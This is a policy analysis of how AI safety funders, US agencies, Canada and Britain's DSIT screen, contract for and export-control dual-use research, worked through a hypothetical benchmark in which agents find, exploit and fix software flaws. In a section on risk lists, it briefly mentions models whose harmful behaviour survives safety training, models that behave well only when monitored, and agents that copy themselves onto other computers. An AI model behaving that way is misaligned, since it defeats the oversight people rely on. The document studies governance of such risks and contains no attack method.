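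The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that gives about $5 million a year in AI safety grants, has published a call that limits topics more tightly and does not mention capability side effects. It considers work in only four areas: automated research and forecasting, security technology, safe interaction among many agents, and neurotechnology. Within these areas, it sets a much higher bar for work it has not listed. The listed work includes open-source agents that generate hypotheses and run experiments, and AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Under the primary-contribution test, a project to build such a research agent would look like capability work, because its main output is a system that does a job better.

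Reviewers at any of these funders may still mark a proposal down because it could advance AI capabilities. But applicants cannot see that from the scope clauses, and nothing in writing discourages a researcher from applying with a project that would advance capabilities more than safety.

### Exclusions that only narrow a programme

The Cooperative AI Foundation says it excludes some topics because they have funding through other channels, some because they concern single agents, and others because they fall outside the call's technical focus. Only one of its ten exclusions is about making AI more capable. The others include interpretability and oversight of individual agents, as well as clearly protective work such as defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules.

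The foundation also excludes AI that helps people negotiate or mediate, which the Foresight Institute says it wants. The foundation wants research on the safety of groups of AI agents, and helping humans cooperate is a different goal, so the two funders can differ without either thinking the other reckless. Similarly, the foundation excludes commercial products because it wants to pay for work that markets would not do.

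Coefficient Giving excludes proposals from its AI governance call if they fit one of its other AI calls better, and directs them to a different form. Its technical call set a high bar for three topics, including new designs for more transparent models. Its stated reasons were unrelated to danger. It said these topics had attracted more interest than progress and that its staff might lack the expertise to recognise good proposals.

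A funder may exclude many topics only because it has a small budget and a narrow plan, so the length of its exclusion list is not a reliable measure of its caution.

### What US agencies write into grant notices

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) banned automated surveillance in future grants after its money had paid for surveillance it had not intended. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes how HUD gave public housing officials money to reduce crime, which some of them spent on security cameras. Some officials then used facial recognition to track tenants, and searched recordings for lease violations that could justify evictions. When members of Congress demanded that HUD intervene, the department replied that the officials had broken no rules, because the grant programme at the time banned neither other uses of the cameras nor their AI features.

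To see how often agencies set such conditions in advance, Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 federal notices of funding opportunity, the government's equivalent of calls for proposals, from Grants.gov for 2009 to 2024. They searched the notices for 13 AI-related terms taken from White House guidance and found 633 matches. After reading these and discarding irrelevant ones, such as a mention of machine learning in a standard appendix, they had 407 notices that funded AI work or encouraged the use of AI. Of these, 124 treated AI as a research area, 60 had an AI tool as a main outcome, and another 109 only suggested AI as a means to another goal.

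Only nine of the 407 calls had explicit rules on developing or using AI. The National Institute of Justice, for example, required applicants to deliver prototypes of tools against human trafficking so that a third party could audit them. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution. In one State Department programme, officials restricted AI projects partly because they had no expert who could assess them. Most of these rules concern disclosure, copyright, explainability or the agency's own expertise, and would do little to keep dangerous research results from attackers.

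The nine notices are weak evidence about AI research funding as a whole. Bateyko and Levy left out defence and intelligence agencies, and their sample also lacks the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, probably because those two publish notices on their own sites. Other agencies often did not upload the full text. The study is more informative about agencies that pay others to use AI. The lack of conditions is a problem there because agencies can rarely add rules once funding begins and seldom use their power to take money back.

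White House policy may partly explain the gap. Guidance from 2024 required federal agencies to manage the risks of their own AI systems but explicitly exempted grants, and its 2025 replacement does not apply to grant programmes either. The same administration's biosecurity policy attached risk controls to grant funding, so officials knew how to write such conditions.

HUD's ban should work better than a similar ban in a research grant. The housing officials who signed the agreement also control the cameras, so the department can forbid a particular use and check for it. A research team can promise not to attack anyone with its own results, but it can't promise that for everyone who reads the paper.

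### One benchmark under three calls

Suppose the university team that wants to test how well AI agents find software flaws builds its benchmark from old versions of open-source programs, each with a serious flaw that the developers have since fixed. An agent gets the old code and earns points for finding the flaw, writing an exploit (an input that uses the flaw to break into the program), and fixing the flaw. A computer scores every answer. Each part of this hypothetical proposal resembles work that at least one of these funders has invited.

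OpenAI would probably like the parts on locating and repairing flaws, since both are close to its own project suggestions. The exploit is the difficult part because a reviewer could see it as a test of attacking skill and apply the exclusion. The team could equally argue that an exploit proves the flaw is real, as defenders often need to do. OpenAI's strong preference for practical defensive tools over tests might also hurt the team's chances. Publishing the tasks openly would help, because OpenAI gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their work.

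Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed in April 2025, would have pushed the team in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy listed "cyberoffense" among the capabilities it most wanted to test. It was particularly interested in benchmarks that cover the entire kill chain, from preparing an attack to the final damage. It preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general ones, and wanted tasks hard enough to challenge world-class experts, probably for days. The exploit would have been the most valuable part of the proposal, and the repair would have mattered little. To compete, the team would have had to add later stages of an attack and compare agents' scores with what particular kinds of attacker can do.

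Open Philanthropy also wanted benchmark builders to keep some representative tasks private, because a model's score means little if the tasks were in its training data. Keeping tasks private also makes them less useful to attackers, but the scientific reason applies even to harmless tasks. Some of Open Philanthropy's optional preferences might increase the capability risk. It favoured fine-grained scores over a simple pass or fail, and tasks that give an agent feedback along the way. These features make a test more informative but also more useful for training models.

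The Cooperative AI Foundation would probably reject the benchmark, with or without exploits, because it tests one agent at a time. The team could redesign it to address a real multi-agent safety question by putting agents from several companies on a shared network and measuring whether together they find flaws that none finds alone. If the team also built software to coordinate the agents, and the main result was that the group found more flaws, the project would fail the primary-contribution test and be excluded again.

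Including an exploit can make a proposal ineligible at OpenAI, whereas Open Philanthropy came close to requiring one. At the Cooperative AI Foundation, eligibility depends on the number of agents. In three separate proposals, a team could honestly describe much of the same work as defence for OpenAI, as the measurement of offence for Open Philanthropy, and as research on groups of agents for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

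### Relabelling and how reviewers can respond

Applicants can gain a lot by relabeling their work. The flaw-finding team could call its exploits "validation" when applying to OpenAI and "offensive capability" when applying to Open Philanthropy. For the Alignment Project, it could present the benchmark as a study of a new threat, namely what a misaligned agent could break into. Rewriting also takes little work, because applications often start short. Open Philanthropy's technical safety call first asked for an expression of interest of only 300 words.

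Relabeling a project helps an applicant most when the funder judges purpose or motivation, as with OpenAI's exclusion, and less when eligibility depends on how the research works. A test of single agents becomes a multi-agent study only if the team adds agents, and a team that claims its tasks take experts days will have to show that they do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's "regardless of framing" wording falls in between, because reviewers must ignore the label but still have to identify the primary contribution from a document the applicant wrote.

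Reviewers can start with a proposal's list of outputs, measure of success and staff budget, which are harder to slant than the introduction and usually more informative. If a team defines success as an agent scoring higher on programming tasks, and no paid staff work on the safety analysis, the project's main contribution is fairly clearly to capabilities. Reviewers can also ask for a measurement, such as how closely scores on a proposed safety benchmark correlate with models' general capability.

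OpenAI asks applicants to explain what they could accomplish with different amounts of money. It may only want to compare budgets, but the answers could also reveal a capabilities project relabelled as safety work. If a team would respond to a halved budget by dropping the safety study and keeping the better-performing system, it considers the system primary.

Funders can also compare how a team describes the same work in different applications. The Alignment Project requires applicants to declare money from other sources, and a reviewer who knows of another application could ask to see how the team described the work in it. The comparison is more useful because UK AISI staff helped shortlisted teams sharpen their account of how the research would reduce risk, so the final text may partly reflect what the institute wanted. UK AISI kept those staff off the final assessment panel to avoid bias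 towards the projects they had advised.

These checks all test whether the description matches the work. They would not help much with the flaw-finding benchmark, because an attacker could use its tasks to train an agent even if every description of it were accurate.

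## Screening proposals and applicants before an award

A scope clause excludes whole kinds of research, but a funder still has to examine the remaining proposals. In project screening, the funder considers what people could do with the research. In applicant screening, it checks who the researchers are, who else pays them and whom they work with. The two are easy to confuse because funders tend to discuss both as security matters. But a project and its applicants are separate sources of risk. For example, a team with no foreign ties can still build something dangerous.

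### Horizon Europe's self-assessment

Project screening in Horizon Europe starts with a form that applicants fill in themselves. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* has a chapter on AI alongside others on personal data, animals and human participants, and treats potential misuse of results as an issue relevant to all of them. Karatzas (2022) noted that AI was a new entry when Horizon Europe began.

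The form's question on AI is very broad. In the version in the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* (2026), applicants must say whether their work involves "the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence". Those who answer yes must explain whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address them. A historian who sorts old letters with a language model has to answer yes. In a call for AI research every applicant does, so the answer can't help officials find the risky projects. They have to rely on the explanation, where the question leads applicants to discuss matters such as privacy and discrimination more than what an attacker could do with the results.

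Scientific reviewers also assess the technical robustness of any AI system in the proposal, and Karatzas says the ethics experts take that assessment into account. Robustness means roughly that a system keeps working when conditions change or someone interferes with it. It is less reassuring in an agent that finds flaws in other people's software than in software that reads medical scans, because an attacker would also prefer a reliable agent.

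The ethics experts can clear a project, clear it on conditions or refuse clearance. But they will only think to require, say, a secure server for the flaw-finding team's hardest tasks if the team's answers or their own knowledge of computer security alert them to the problem.

Applicants to Eurostars, a European programme for small companies that do research, assess the ethics of their own projects. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026) lists AI and "misuse or malevolent use" among the most common ethics issues. Eureka warns applicants that ethics checks and audits may follow.

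### The American rules on dangerous biology

The most detailed project screening comes from the life sciences. US policies from 2012 onwards covered "dual-use research of concern", where "dual-use" means usable for both benefit and deliberate harm. Reviewers checked whether a project involved a listed pathogen or toxin, and whether the experiment was of a listed kind, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit.

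A 2024 policy combined the earlier rules and also covered pathogens that researchers might make more likely to cause a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* gave its starting date as May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous), at least until the government revised the policy. Agencies had to report any exceptions to the White House science office for review, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

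The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 text and has no list of agents. It classes a project as dangerous gain-of-function research if the project is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, and bringing back an extinct agent. Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund research that only has the potential to become dangerous in this way, but an independent body must review it first.

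The lead researcher makes the initial judgement and has to confirm it in writing. If the project might meet the definition, the researcher analyses its risks and benefits with a university review group of at least five members with relevant expertise. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to change the experiments so that no prohibited research takes place, rather than just promise to do that research more carefully. The independent body, which serves the whole government, then has about 90 days to make a recommendation before the agency decides.

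The policy also allows the independent body to check researchers' claims that their work is harmless, by auditing up to 25% of these declarations at random each year. A researcher whose project turns out to be dangerous must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or university that fails to recognise and report the danger can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Few AI funders have comparable rules, and random audits would be especially easy to copy.

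In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the review procedure was in place. This required setting up the independent body, due by mid-October, and publishing the agencies' guidance, due by mid-November.

### Biology done on a computer

The new policy mostly exempts AI research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" to the US government takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on the computational results.

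Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences, the White House science office will convene a group of officials to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives this group no power to hold up a grant. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates the group's role by reporting that a new oversight body would review the use of AI in this field.

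Suppose a team trains a model on viral genomes and uses it to design a variant that existing drugs would not stop. If the project produces the genetic sequence only on a computer, the ban does not apply. A second proposal to build the virus would come under the policy, and an agency would probably have to reject it. Checking at this stage is reasonable if building the virus is the hard part. It works less well if the first team publishes its model, because the people who build the virus may be abroad or have no federal grant.

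Screening orders for genetic material would also cover people who never apply for a grant. According to Nextgov, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in June 2026 that called for mandatory screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

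The American ban would not have covered the drug-discovery experiment that identified chemical weapons, because the work was done entirely on a computer and involved chemicals rather than biological agents.

### What a list for AI would contain

A list of pathogens is easy to apply because a laboratory either works with anthrax or it doesn't. AI has no close equivalent. The same language model can help a hospital write letters or a criminal write malicious software, so a list of risky models would cover most of the field. A list of outcomes, like the seven in the American policy, is more promising.

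Some of the seven have fairly direct counterparts in AI. Resistance to treatment resembles harmful behaviour that survives a model's safety training. A pathogen that evades detection resembles a model that behaves well only when people are monitoring it. A pathogen that spreads more easily would correspond to an AI agent that copies itself onto other computers. An AI list would also need entries without a biological parallel, such as breaking into computer systems without human help or stripping the safeguards from a publicly available model.

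Such a list would also cover much safety research, including the backdoored models that Open Philanthropy asked for. Biology has the same conflict, and the US Government policy has reviewers weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. Funders could likewise use a list for AI to pick out projects for review, but reviewers would still have to judge each one.

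A list for AI would also need thresholds based on how much a project adds to what attackers can already do. An agent that finds a few simple software flaws is no threat if free tools already find them. That baseline rises whenever a company releases a better model. The American biology policy requires a review of its text at least every four years, but an AI list reviewed on that schedule would be out of date most of the time.

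Congress asked the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, for a list of research areas with possible national security implications. *Getting to ‘Yes’* (Zhang, 2024) reports that the NSF advised against producing one, based on a report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. JASON found that a list could restrict researchers too much or fail to address less obvious risks. This objection is strong against an entry such as "artificial intelligence", but weaker against a short list of specific outcomes if reviewers may also look at projects outside it.

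### Uses that the applicant does not foresee

A funder that relies on self-declaration needs applicants to be honest. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former head of the White House science office, suggested in a discussion of NSF's security review that applicants would word their proposals to avoid triggering it. The worrying parts of a project might then appear only in its annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's chief research security official, replied that her office was teaching the agency's programme officers what to look for and that they had begun to flag concerns. A funder could also run random audits.

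Risks that honest applicants overlook are harder to catch, because an audit for false statements will not reveal them. The chemists who ran the drug-discovery experiment wrote that they had never considered misuse until conference organisers invited them to speak about it, although they had worked in the field for years. If a funder's form had asked whether their work could be misused, they would presumably have ticked "no" in good faith.

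Harm from AI research is harder to foresee. Under the American biology policy, research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts can often judge this for a virus because the question is largely what will happen in the experiment. The flaw-finding team, however, can build its benchmark without anything dangerous happening. The harm would come later, if a stranger trained an agent on the tasks, and its size would depend on the stranger's model and intentions. The team therefore has almost no basis for estimating how likely that harm is.

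A funder would probably learn more by asking the team to list everything it plans to release, such as tasks, scoring code, trained models and records of successful attacks. Someone with experience of breaking into systems could then say which items an attacker would want. The team would only have to describe its own plans, which it knows well, and would not have to imagine how others might misuse them.

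### Canada's rule on affiliations

Screening applicants involves less guesswork than screening proposals, because whether a researcher has a post at a particular university is a matter of fact. Canada screens applicants under the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, which applies to the three federal granting agencies and to the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research facilities. The government phased in the policy for funding opportunities launched from 1 May 2024, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

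The University of Waterloo's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern (STRAC)* explains that the policy combines two lists. The first covers sensitive technology research areas, including AI. The second covers research organisations with links to military, defence or state security bodies that could endanger Canada's national security. A project can be refused under the policy only if it would advance a sensitive area and someone on the team has a tie to a listed organisation.

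A disqualifying tie can be an affiliation, funding or in-kind support. NSERC, the agency that funds science and engineering, states in its *Implementation of the STRAC Policy* (2024) slides that an application "will not be funded if any of the researchers involved" has such a tie. Applicants covered by the rule must also attest that they comply, according to *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*, a notice from ISED, the federal innovation department.

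The rule applies only to projects that "advance" AI, so it should not cover our historian, who uses a language model to sort letters. But it treats all projects that do advance AI the same, however dangerous they are. A study of why models refuse harmful requests would face the same check as a study of how to make agents better at hacking. Either would fail if any team member had a listed tie and pass otherwise.

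### NSF's review and its move to a ban

NSF began with a more flexible approach, a review framework it announced in June 2024. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes the framework's three branches. Analysts first check whether senior researchers hold positions with organisations on government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies, or get research support that raises concern. They then look for appointments or funding that researchers failed to disclose. Finally, a team of five or six people, mostly NSF staff, considers whether the research itself poses a foreseeable risk to national security.

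TRUST is unusual because its third branch screens projects within a procedure about foreign influence. NSF also found this branch the hardest to define. Keiser said that some cases are obvious, such as a quantum computer that could break standard encryption, but that the uses of early-stage research are often less tangible.

Zhang describes several ways NSF could respond to a concern without refusing funding. It might explain its worries to the team, get researchers to give up money from a troubling source, or ask for more frequent reports. If a project moved into a sensitive area, NSF might consult defence officials about whether it belonged with them. An AI evaluation project transferred this way could still be funded but no longer be open.

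NSF started by screening proposals on quantum technology. It planned to add other areas later, including AI and machine learning, according to Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024). Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* now tells researchers that work on critical or emerging technologies may get additional scrutiny "depending on the circumstances".

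In July 2026 NSF announced that senior researchers on its grants may not collaborate on the funded work with organisations on certain government lists, or with those organisations' employees. They also may not hold a position with such an organisation or take research support from it while the grant lasts. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. According to Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks*, NSF said its existing policies did not deal adequately with the risk.

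When they submit a proposal, researchers and their universities will have to certify that they comply with the NSF's restrictions on collaborating with certain foreign entities. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* gave 1 October 2026 as the intended starting date.

Accounts differ on how much the ban covers. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) reports that it applies to nearly all Chinese research institutions, while Rochester tells its staff that the lists include "a significant number" of them. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list, which NSF's earlier review apparently used, contains 130 organisations, mostly Chinese but also Russian and Iranian, according to The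 Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026).

These lists change, which is a problem for long projects. In August, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign research ties and flagged, among others, Virginia Tech's relationship with Shandong University in China. The US had added Shandong to its blacklist only in July 2026. Virginia Tech replied that the active collaboration had ended in 2019 and that the recent joint papers came from earlier work. An AI team that publishes with a foreign colleague today can't know whether that colleague's employer will be on a list when the team next applies for a grant.

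The ban also depends little on what the research is about. It would prohibit a, joint paper with an employee of a listed university on how to detect deceptive models, but allow an all-American team to build a powerful hacking agent. Such a rule may still reduce the deliberate transfer of unpublished methods, which is one of NSF's concerns, but it can do little about published work.

### Burden and the funders' reply

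Universities and researchers complain that screening is slow, vague and too broad. NSF originally replied that its screening would be proportionate. In its 2024 memo, it promised "minimally disruptive" safeguards and warned against curtailing useful work out of excessive caution. Staff would apply the TRUST review only after the scientific review, so proposals rejected on scientific grounds would not go through it. Keiser also argued that researchers whose proposals NSF refused might look for funding elsewhere.

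NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds over 11,000, and Keiser said her office was "very nervous" about examining all its grants case by case. The ban may partly be a response to that volume, because staff can check a name against a list far faster than they can assess what a piece of mathematics might lead to. If so, NSF has reduced its workload by giving up the proportionality it promised in 2024.

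The Government of Canada has published figures for an older set of rules, the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, as applied to one group of grants from July 2021 to July 2022. Of the 1,158 applications subject to the guidelines, 48 (about 4%) went to national security agencies for advice. The funder refused 32 of those 48 because the agencies found risks that no safeguard could reduce enough. Overall, 59% of the applications won funding, in line with the success rate before the guidelines.

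These numbers support the claim that most applicants lose little, but two-thirds of the applications referred to the security agencies failed. NSERC told the House of Commons that in many of the referred cases the advice was that the risks were well mitigated, though only 16 of the 48 passed. (A speaker quoted on openparliament.ca gave the number of refusals as 34, not 32.) The figures don't show whether the refusals prevented any harm.

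Another complaint was that the guidelines' list of sensitive areas was too broad. In University Affairs' *Researchers decry a lack of clarity under national security risk assessments*, a researcher named Özsu challenged anyone to find a field of science or engineering that the list did not cover. The newer affiliations policy partly addresses this by naming organisations as well as technologies, so researchers can check their own ties before they apply.

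The US government's new policy on high-risk life sciences research requires universities to set up review groups, train researchers every year and certify every application under penalty of law. The government says the policy will reduce the burden. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, describes it as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. A single standard should help, but with these requirements the saving for universities is hard to see. An AI funder that copied the whole procedure would impose the same work on small teams that often ask for less than £200,000. Random audits and a short list of outcomes would be much less work for them.

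Funders could also explain refusals with little effort, at least where the reasons are not secret. According to the speaker on openparliament.ca, the funder gave no further explanation to Canadian applicants it turned down on security grounds. Without one, a team cannot tell whether to change its partner, topic or publication plan before reapplying.

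## What a grant agreement controls and what it lets through

After a team passes screening, its funder can hold it to the approved purpose mainly through the grant agreement. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published its standard agreement for the projects it funds under the Alignment Project, though other members of the coalition may use different terms. DSIT's agreement gives it close control over how a team spends the money, but very little over how anyone uses the results.

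### Keeping the team to its plan

A recipient may spend the grant only on the "Funded Activities" described in an annex, and may not change those activities. DSIT can change them, including their scope, with reasonable written notice. If the flaw-finding team won a grant to build its benchmark, it could not switch halfway through to training a better hacking agent, even if the work led there naturally.

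The annex, which each project fills in, determines how much this restriction excludes. If the annex said only "build a benchmark of software flaws", the team could include working exploits or leave them out. A list of every planned output would make clear whether exploits were included. The team's application is also part of the agreement, but it ranks below the terms and the other annexes if they conflict. A funder that wants the hardest tasks kept on a secure server should therefore write that into the annex, or into the covering letter, which ranks first.

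Under the model agreement, DSIT reviews each grant every month, using the team's monthly reports. It can then let the project continue, change the amount of funding, redefine the performance measures, require remedial work or end the grant. It normally pays in arrears, once it is satisfied that the team has done the work and paid for it. DSIT therefore keeps some leverage until the grant ends, because it always owes the team for the latest month. But the reviews compare progress with agreed milestones, so officials would probably notice a benchmark that was behind schedule sooner than one that had become more useful to attackers.

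DSIT can also refuse, at its sole discretion, any match funding, which is money from someone else towards the same activities. The team must disclose the amount, purpose and source before it receives any. DSIT could therefore stop the team from taking a defence company's money for part of the benchmark, but the company could still pay for a separate project that reused the tasks. DSIT could object to that only if the company's activities were likely to bring the project or the department into disrepute, which an ordinary defence contractor's probably would not.

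The recipient must obey export-control law and try to ensure that no money or assets from the grant support people or groups associated with terrorism. Giving DSIT materially misleading information in the application counts as a default, so a team that disguised a capabilities project as safety work could later lose its grant. After a default, DSIT can suspend or reduce payments, end the agreement, or demand repayment of some or all of the money within 30 days. If DSIT thinks the team can fix the problem, it must first give the team a reasonable chance to do so.

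The default terms also require the recipient to tell DSIT about a merger, a sale of nearly all its assets, or a change in who owns more than half of its voting shares. DSIT can act if it reasonably believes the change would raise national security concerns. This gives DSIT some protection if a foreign buyer takes over a start-up mid-project. The requirement will rarely matter for universities because they usually have no shares to sell.

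These controls are short-lived because the agreement lasts only as long as the funding. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly. Auditors can examine a recipient's compliance for up to seven years afterwards, but they would check only what the recipient did with the grant.

DSIT seems to have adapted a general government template without much thought about dangerous research. The published version still has cross-references to a nonexistent "paragraph 0" and a comment from an editor asking whether the list of defaults needs changing. That list covers bribery, insolvency and subsidy law in some detail but does not mention military use of the results or the release of dangerous capabilities.

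### Who may use the results

The recipient owns what it produces. In return, DSIT gets a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable licence, and can sub-license the same rights to others. The licence covers material such as reports, databases, systems and know-how. Its stated purpose is "supporting other projects", and the permitted uses include publishing the material and selling products that contain it, "for use by any person".

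The licence does not limit those other projects to civilian or safety work. DSIT could sub-license the flaw-finding tasks to a military cyber unit, or to a company that wanted to train an agent on them, without asking the team. The clause seems intended more to stop the government paying twice for the same work than to supply the armed forces, and DSIT may never use it that way. But if it did, a researcher who applied because the programme was about AI safety would have no contractual grounds to object.

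A separate clause lets both sides use "techniques, ideas or know-how" from the project in their normal business, provided they don't disclose each other's confidential information or infringe each other's intellectual property. The clause doesn't limit this use to civilian or safety work either. If the team found a way of prompting agents that made them much better at writing exploits, its members could use the method in paid work for a security firm.

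A funder could hardly write an effective ban on researchers using what they learned from a grant after it ends. They cannot forget it, and few good researchers would accept a grant with that condition. But DSIT could easily narrow its own rights under the licence, which concerns identifiable files.

The closest thing to a limit on purpose comes from subsidy law. The funded activities have to be research-based and non-commercial, and the team needs DSIT's consent before it sells or changes the use of any asset bought or improved with the grant. A trained model probably doesn't count as such an asset, though a lawyer might argue that it does, because the agreement's examples are equipment and fixed assets and another clause gives the recipient all rights in its results. Most of the restrictions on the team end with the funding period, but DSIT's licence to spread the results is irrevocable.

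### Limits on publication

DSIT's standard terms give it no general right to review, delay or block a scientific paper. For government research grants, they make the cost of publishing the results an eligible expense. However, the recipient must protect DSIT's confidential information. This could matter if staff at the institute helped to design some of the benchmark's tasks, because the agreement's definition of confidential information includes what the parties develop during the work.

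Applicants asked whether publications would need approval, given how many funders were involved. UK AISI replied that any restrictions would vary case by case with the type of project and the source of funding. Grants would generally follow standard reporting rules, but projects backed by venture capital might face further limits because of commercial or sensitive information. The institute advised applicants to clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results.

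Deciding case by case is sensible when one project produces a mathematical proof and another produces working exploits, because a uniform rule would either restrict the proof for no reason or allow the exploits to be published. But UK AISI's answers to applicants gave no criteria, so a team could not tell in advance which outputs would raise concerns. If DSIT wants a limit on publication, it should agree one before the award, because the standard terms give it no explicit power to add one later. It could remove publication from the funded activities, or end the grant with 30 working days' notice, but the team could probably still publish at its own expense.

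### How export controls apply

Export-control law can restrict a project even where the grant agreement does not. According to the UK government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, a researcher may need a licence to send listed software or technology abroad, or to send anything to a recipient suspected of wanting it for weapons of mass destruction. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Much alignment research probably involves nothing on the control lists, but a set of working exploits would need a more careful check.

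Basic scientific research is exempt, but the law and the government's guidance define it differently. The legal definition, as Imperial College London gives it to its staff, covers work done "principally" to acquire fundamental knowledge and "not primarily" directed towards a practical aim. The guidance says the work must be done "solely" to add to human knowledge and must not address a specific technical problem. A theoretical study of why training produces deceptive models might meet the legal definition, but it would have more trouble meeting the one in the guidance, since people fund such studies to prevent deception.

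The Alignment Project's criteria make the exemption harder to claim. Proposals had to show "actionability", which UK AISI explained as producing outputs that are clear, tangible and relevant to real-world needs. A team that argues this well also supplies evidence that its research has a practical aim.

Officials and universities often use technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9, to decide what counts as basic research. The British guidance treats levels of around 1 to 3 as more likely to qualify. In the EU, research at levels 1 and 2 is exempt in most cases, according to SIPRI, which also finds that organisations apply the exemption inconsistently. The British government may be moving away from the scale, although its published guidance still includes it. An undated University of Manchester staff page, *What can be exempt from export controls?*, reports that the government is no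 longer satisfied with a low readiness level as the test and is discussing a replacement with universities.

The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* sets two conditions for the exemption besides a low readiness level. The research must have no links to industry, and no collaborator may claim ownership of the results or impose conditions on publishing them. AI companies help fund the Alignment Project, so some of its grants might fail the first condition. A project could fail the second if its funder asked the team to withhold its most dangerous results as a safeguard.

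Dual-use by design makes the exemption even harder to apply, because it can give even very early research a practical aim. Suppose a mathematician studies how large groups of agents can coordinate with very little communication, under a call that asks applicants to consider both delivery robots and military drones. The work might be at level 1 and involve no software, but the call gives it two practical aims. SIPRI wants governments to clarify when such research is still exempt.

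SIPRI also suggests that funders put export-control questions in their application forms, or fund only organisations that have an internal compliance programme (their own procedures for checking what they export). The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) covers such programmes for research involving dual-use items. The questions would take applicants little effort. A compliance programme is reasonable to require of a large university, but could be a heavy burden for a three-person company.

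Héau (2025), a researcher at SIPRI, points out that universities have found the existing controls hard to apply. New research-security requirements could add to the difficulty. She recommends using the current interest in research security to strengthen controls on intangible transfers of technology. Nearly all of an AI team's exports would be intangible, since it can email an entire benchmark to a colleague abroad.

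Export controls also don't apply to technology in the public domain. Research isn't in the public domain until the public can read it, so under the British guidance a team needs a licence to send controlled research to a foreign journal, but the requirement ends once the research is published. Imperial College London warns its staff, however, that publishing controlled material to get round export controls might be a crime.

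### Routes out of scope after an award

Publication spreads a project's results most widely, and the team will usually not find out who has used them. UK AISI accepts code and prototypes as well as papers as deliverables, and the code and prototypes save later users the most work.

When researchers move, they take their know-how with them. DSIT's agreement is with the university, and UK AISI told applicants that it would end the agreement if the grant holder changed university. The funder would then stop paying, but it could not control what the researcher did with the knowledge they had gained. The terms also do not bar the researcher from taking a job with an arms maker. Export controls cover only some of these transfers of knowledge. British law has no "deemed exports", so a foreign colleague in a British laboratory can learn controlled technology without a licence, although the laboratory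 may need one to send the colleague files after they return home.

A new sponsor that provides follow-on funding can change a project's purpose. The sponsor may seek out such projects, as with the European defence calls that bring in civilian technology. The Alignment Project encourages a commercial version of this by offering companies venture capital in exchange for shares. An investor who wants a return will push the company towards paying customers, some of which may be military. Export authorities will find such companies harder to supervise than universities, because spin-offs are more numerous and, as SIPRI notes, far harder to map and reach.

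Licensing is slower and leaves a record. The university can license its results to any lawful buyer, and DSIT can sub-license them under its own rights. A defence company may prefer a licence even when a paper is freely available, because it gets the code, the right to sell a product and perhaps help from the people who wrote the code.

The most important route probably depends on what the funder fears. Criminals don't sign licences, so a funder worried about misuse should concentrate on what the team publishes. Armed forces usually want maintained software and technical support, so a funder worried about military use has more reason to focus on follow-on money and licences. DSIT's agreement places no lasting restriction on any of these routes.

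### Field-of-use licences and staged release

A field-of-use licence permits people to use a result only for named purposes. DSIT could add one to its agreement with very little redrafting, by limiting its own licence to "other civilian AI safety projects" and requiring recipients to put similar limits in the licences they grant. Among lawful users, this would prevent much of the use for other purposes that the current licences allow. Narrowing DSIT's own licence would not reduce openness, because the team could still publish whatever it liked.

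The same limit has greater drawbacks if the team attaches it to a public release. Its code would no longer count as open source, since the usual definition rules out restrictions on fields of use. A researcher at an AI company might need a lawyer to find out whether testing a commercial model is "safety" work, and many researchers would use another benchmark. A criminal would ignore the licence, and a company could read the paper and write its own version, because copyright protects the team's code and text but not its method.

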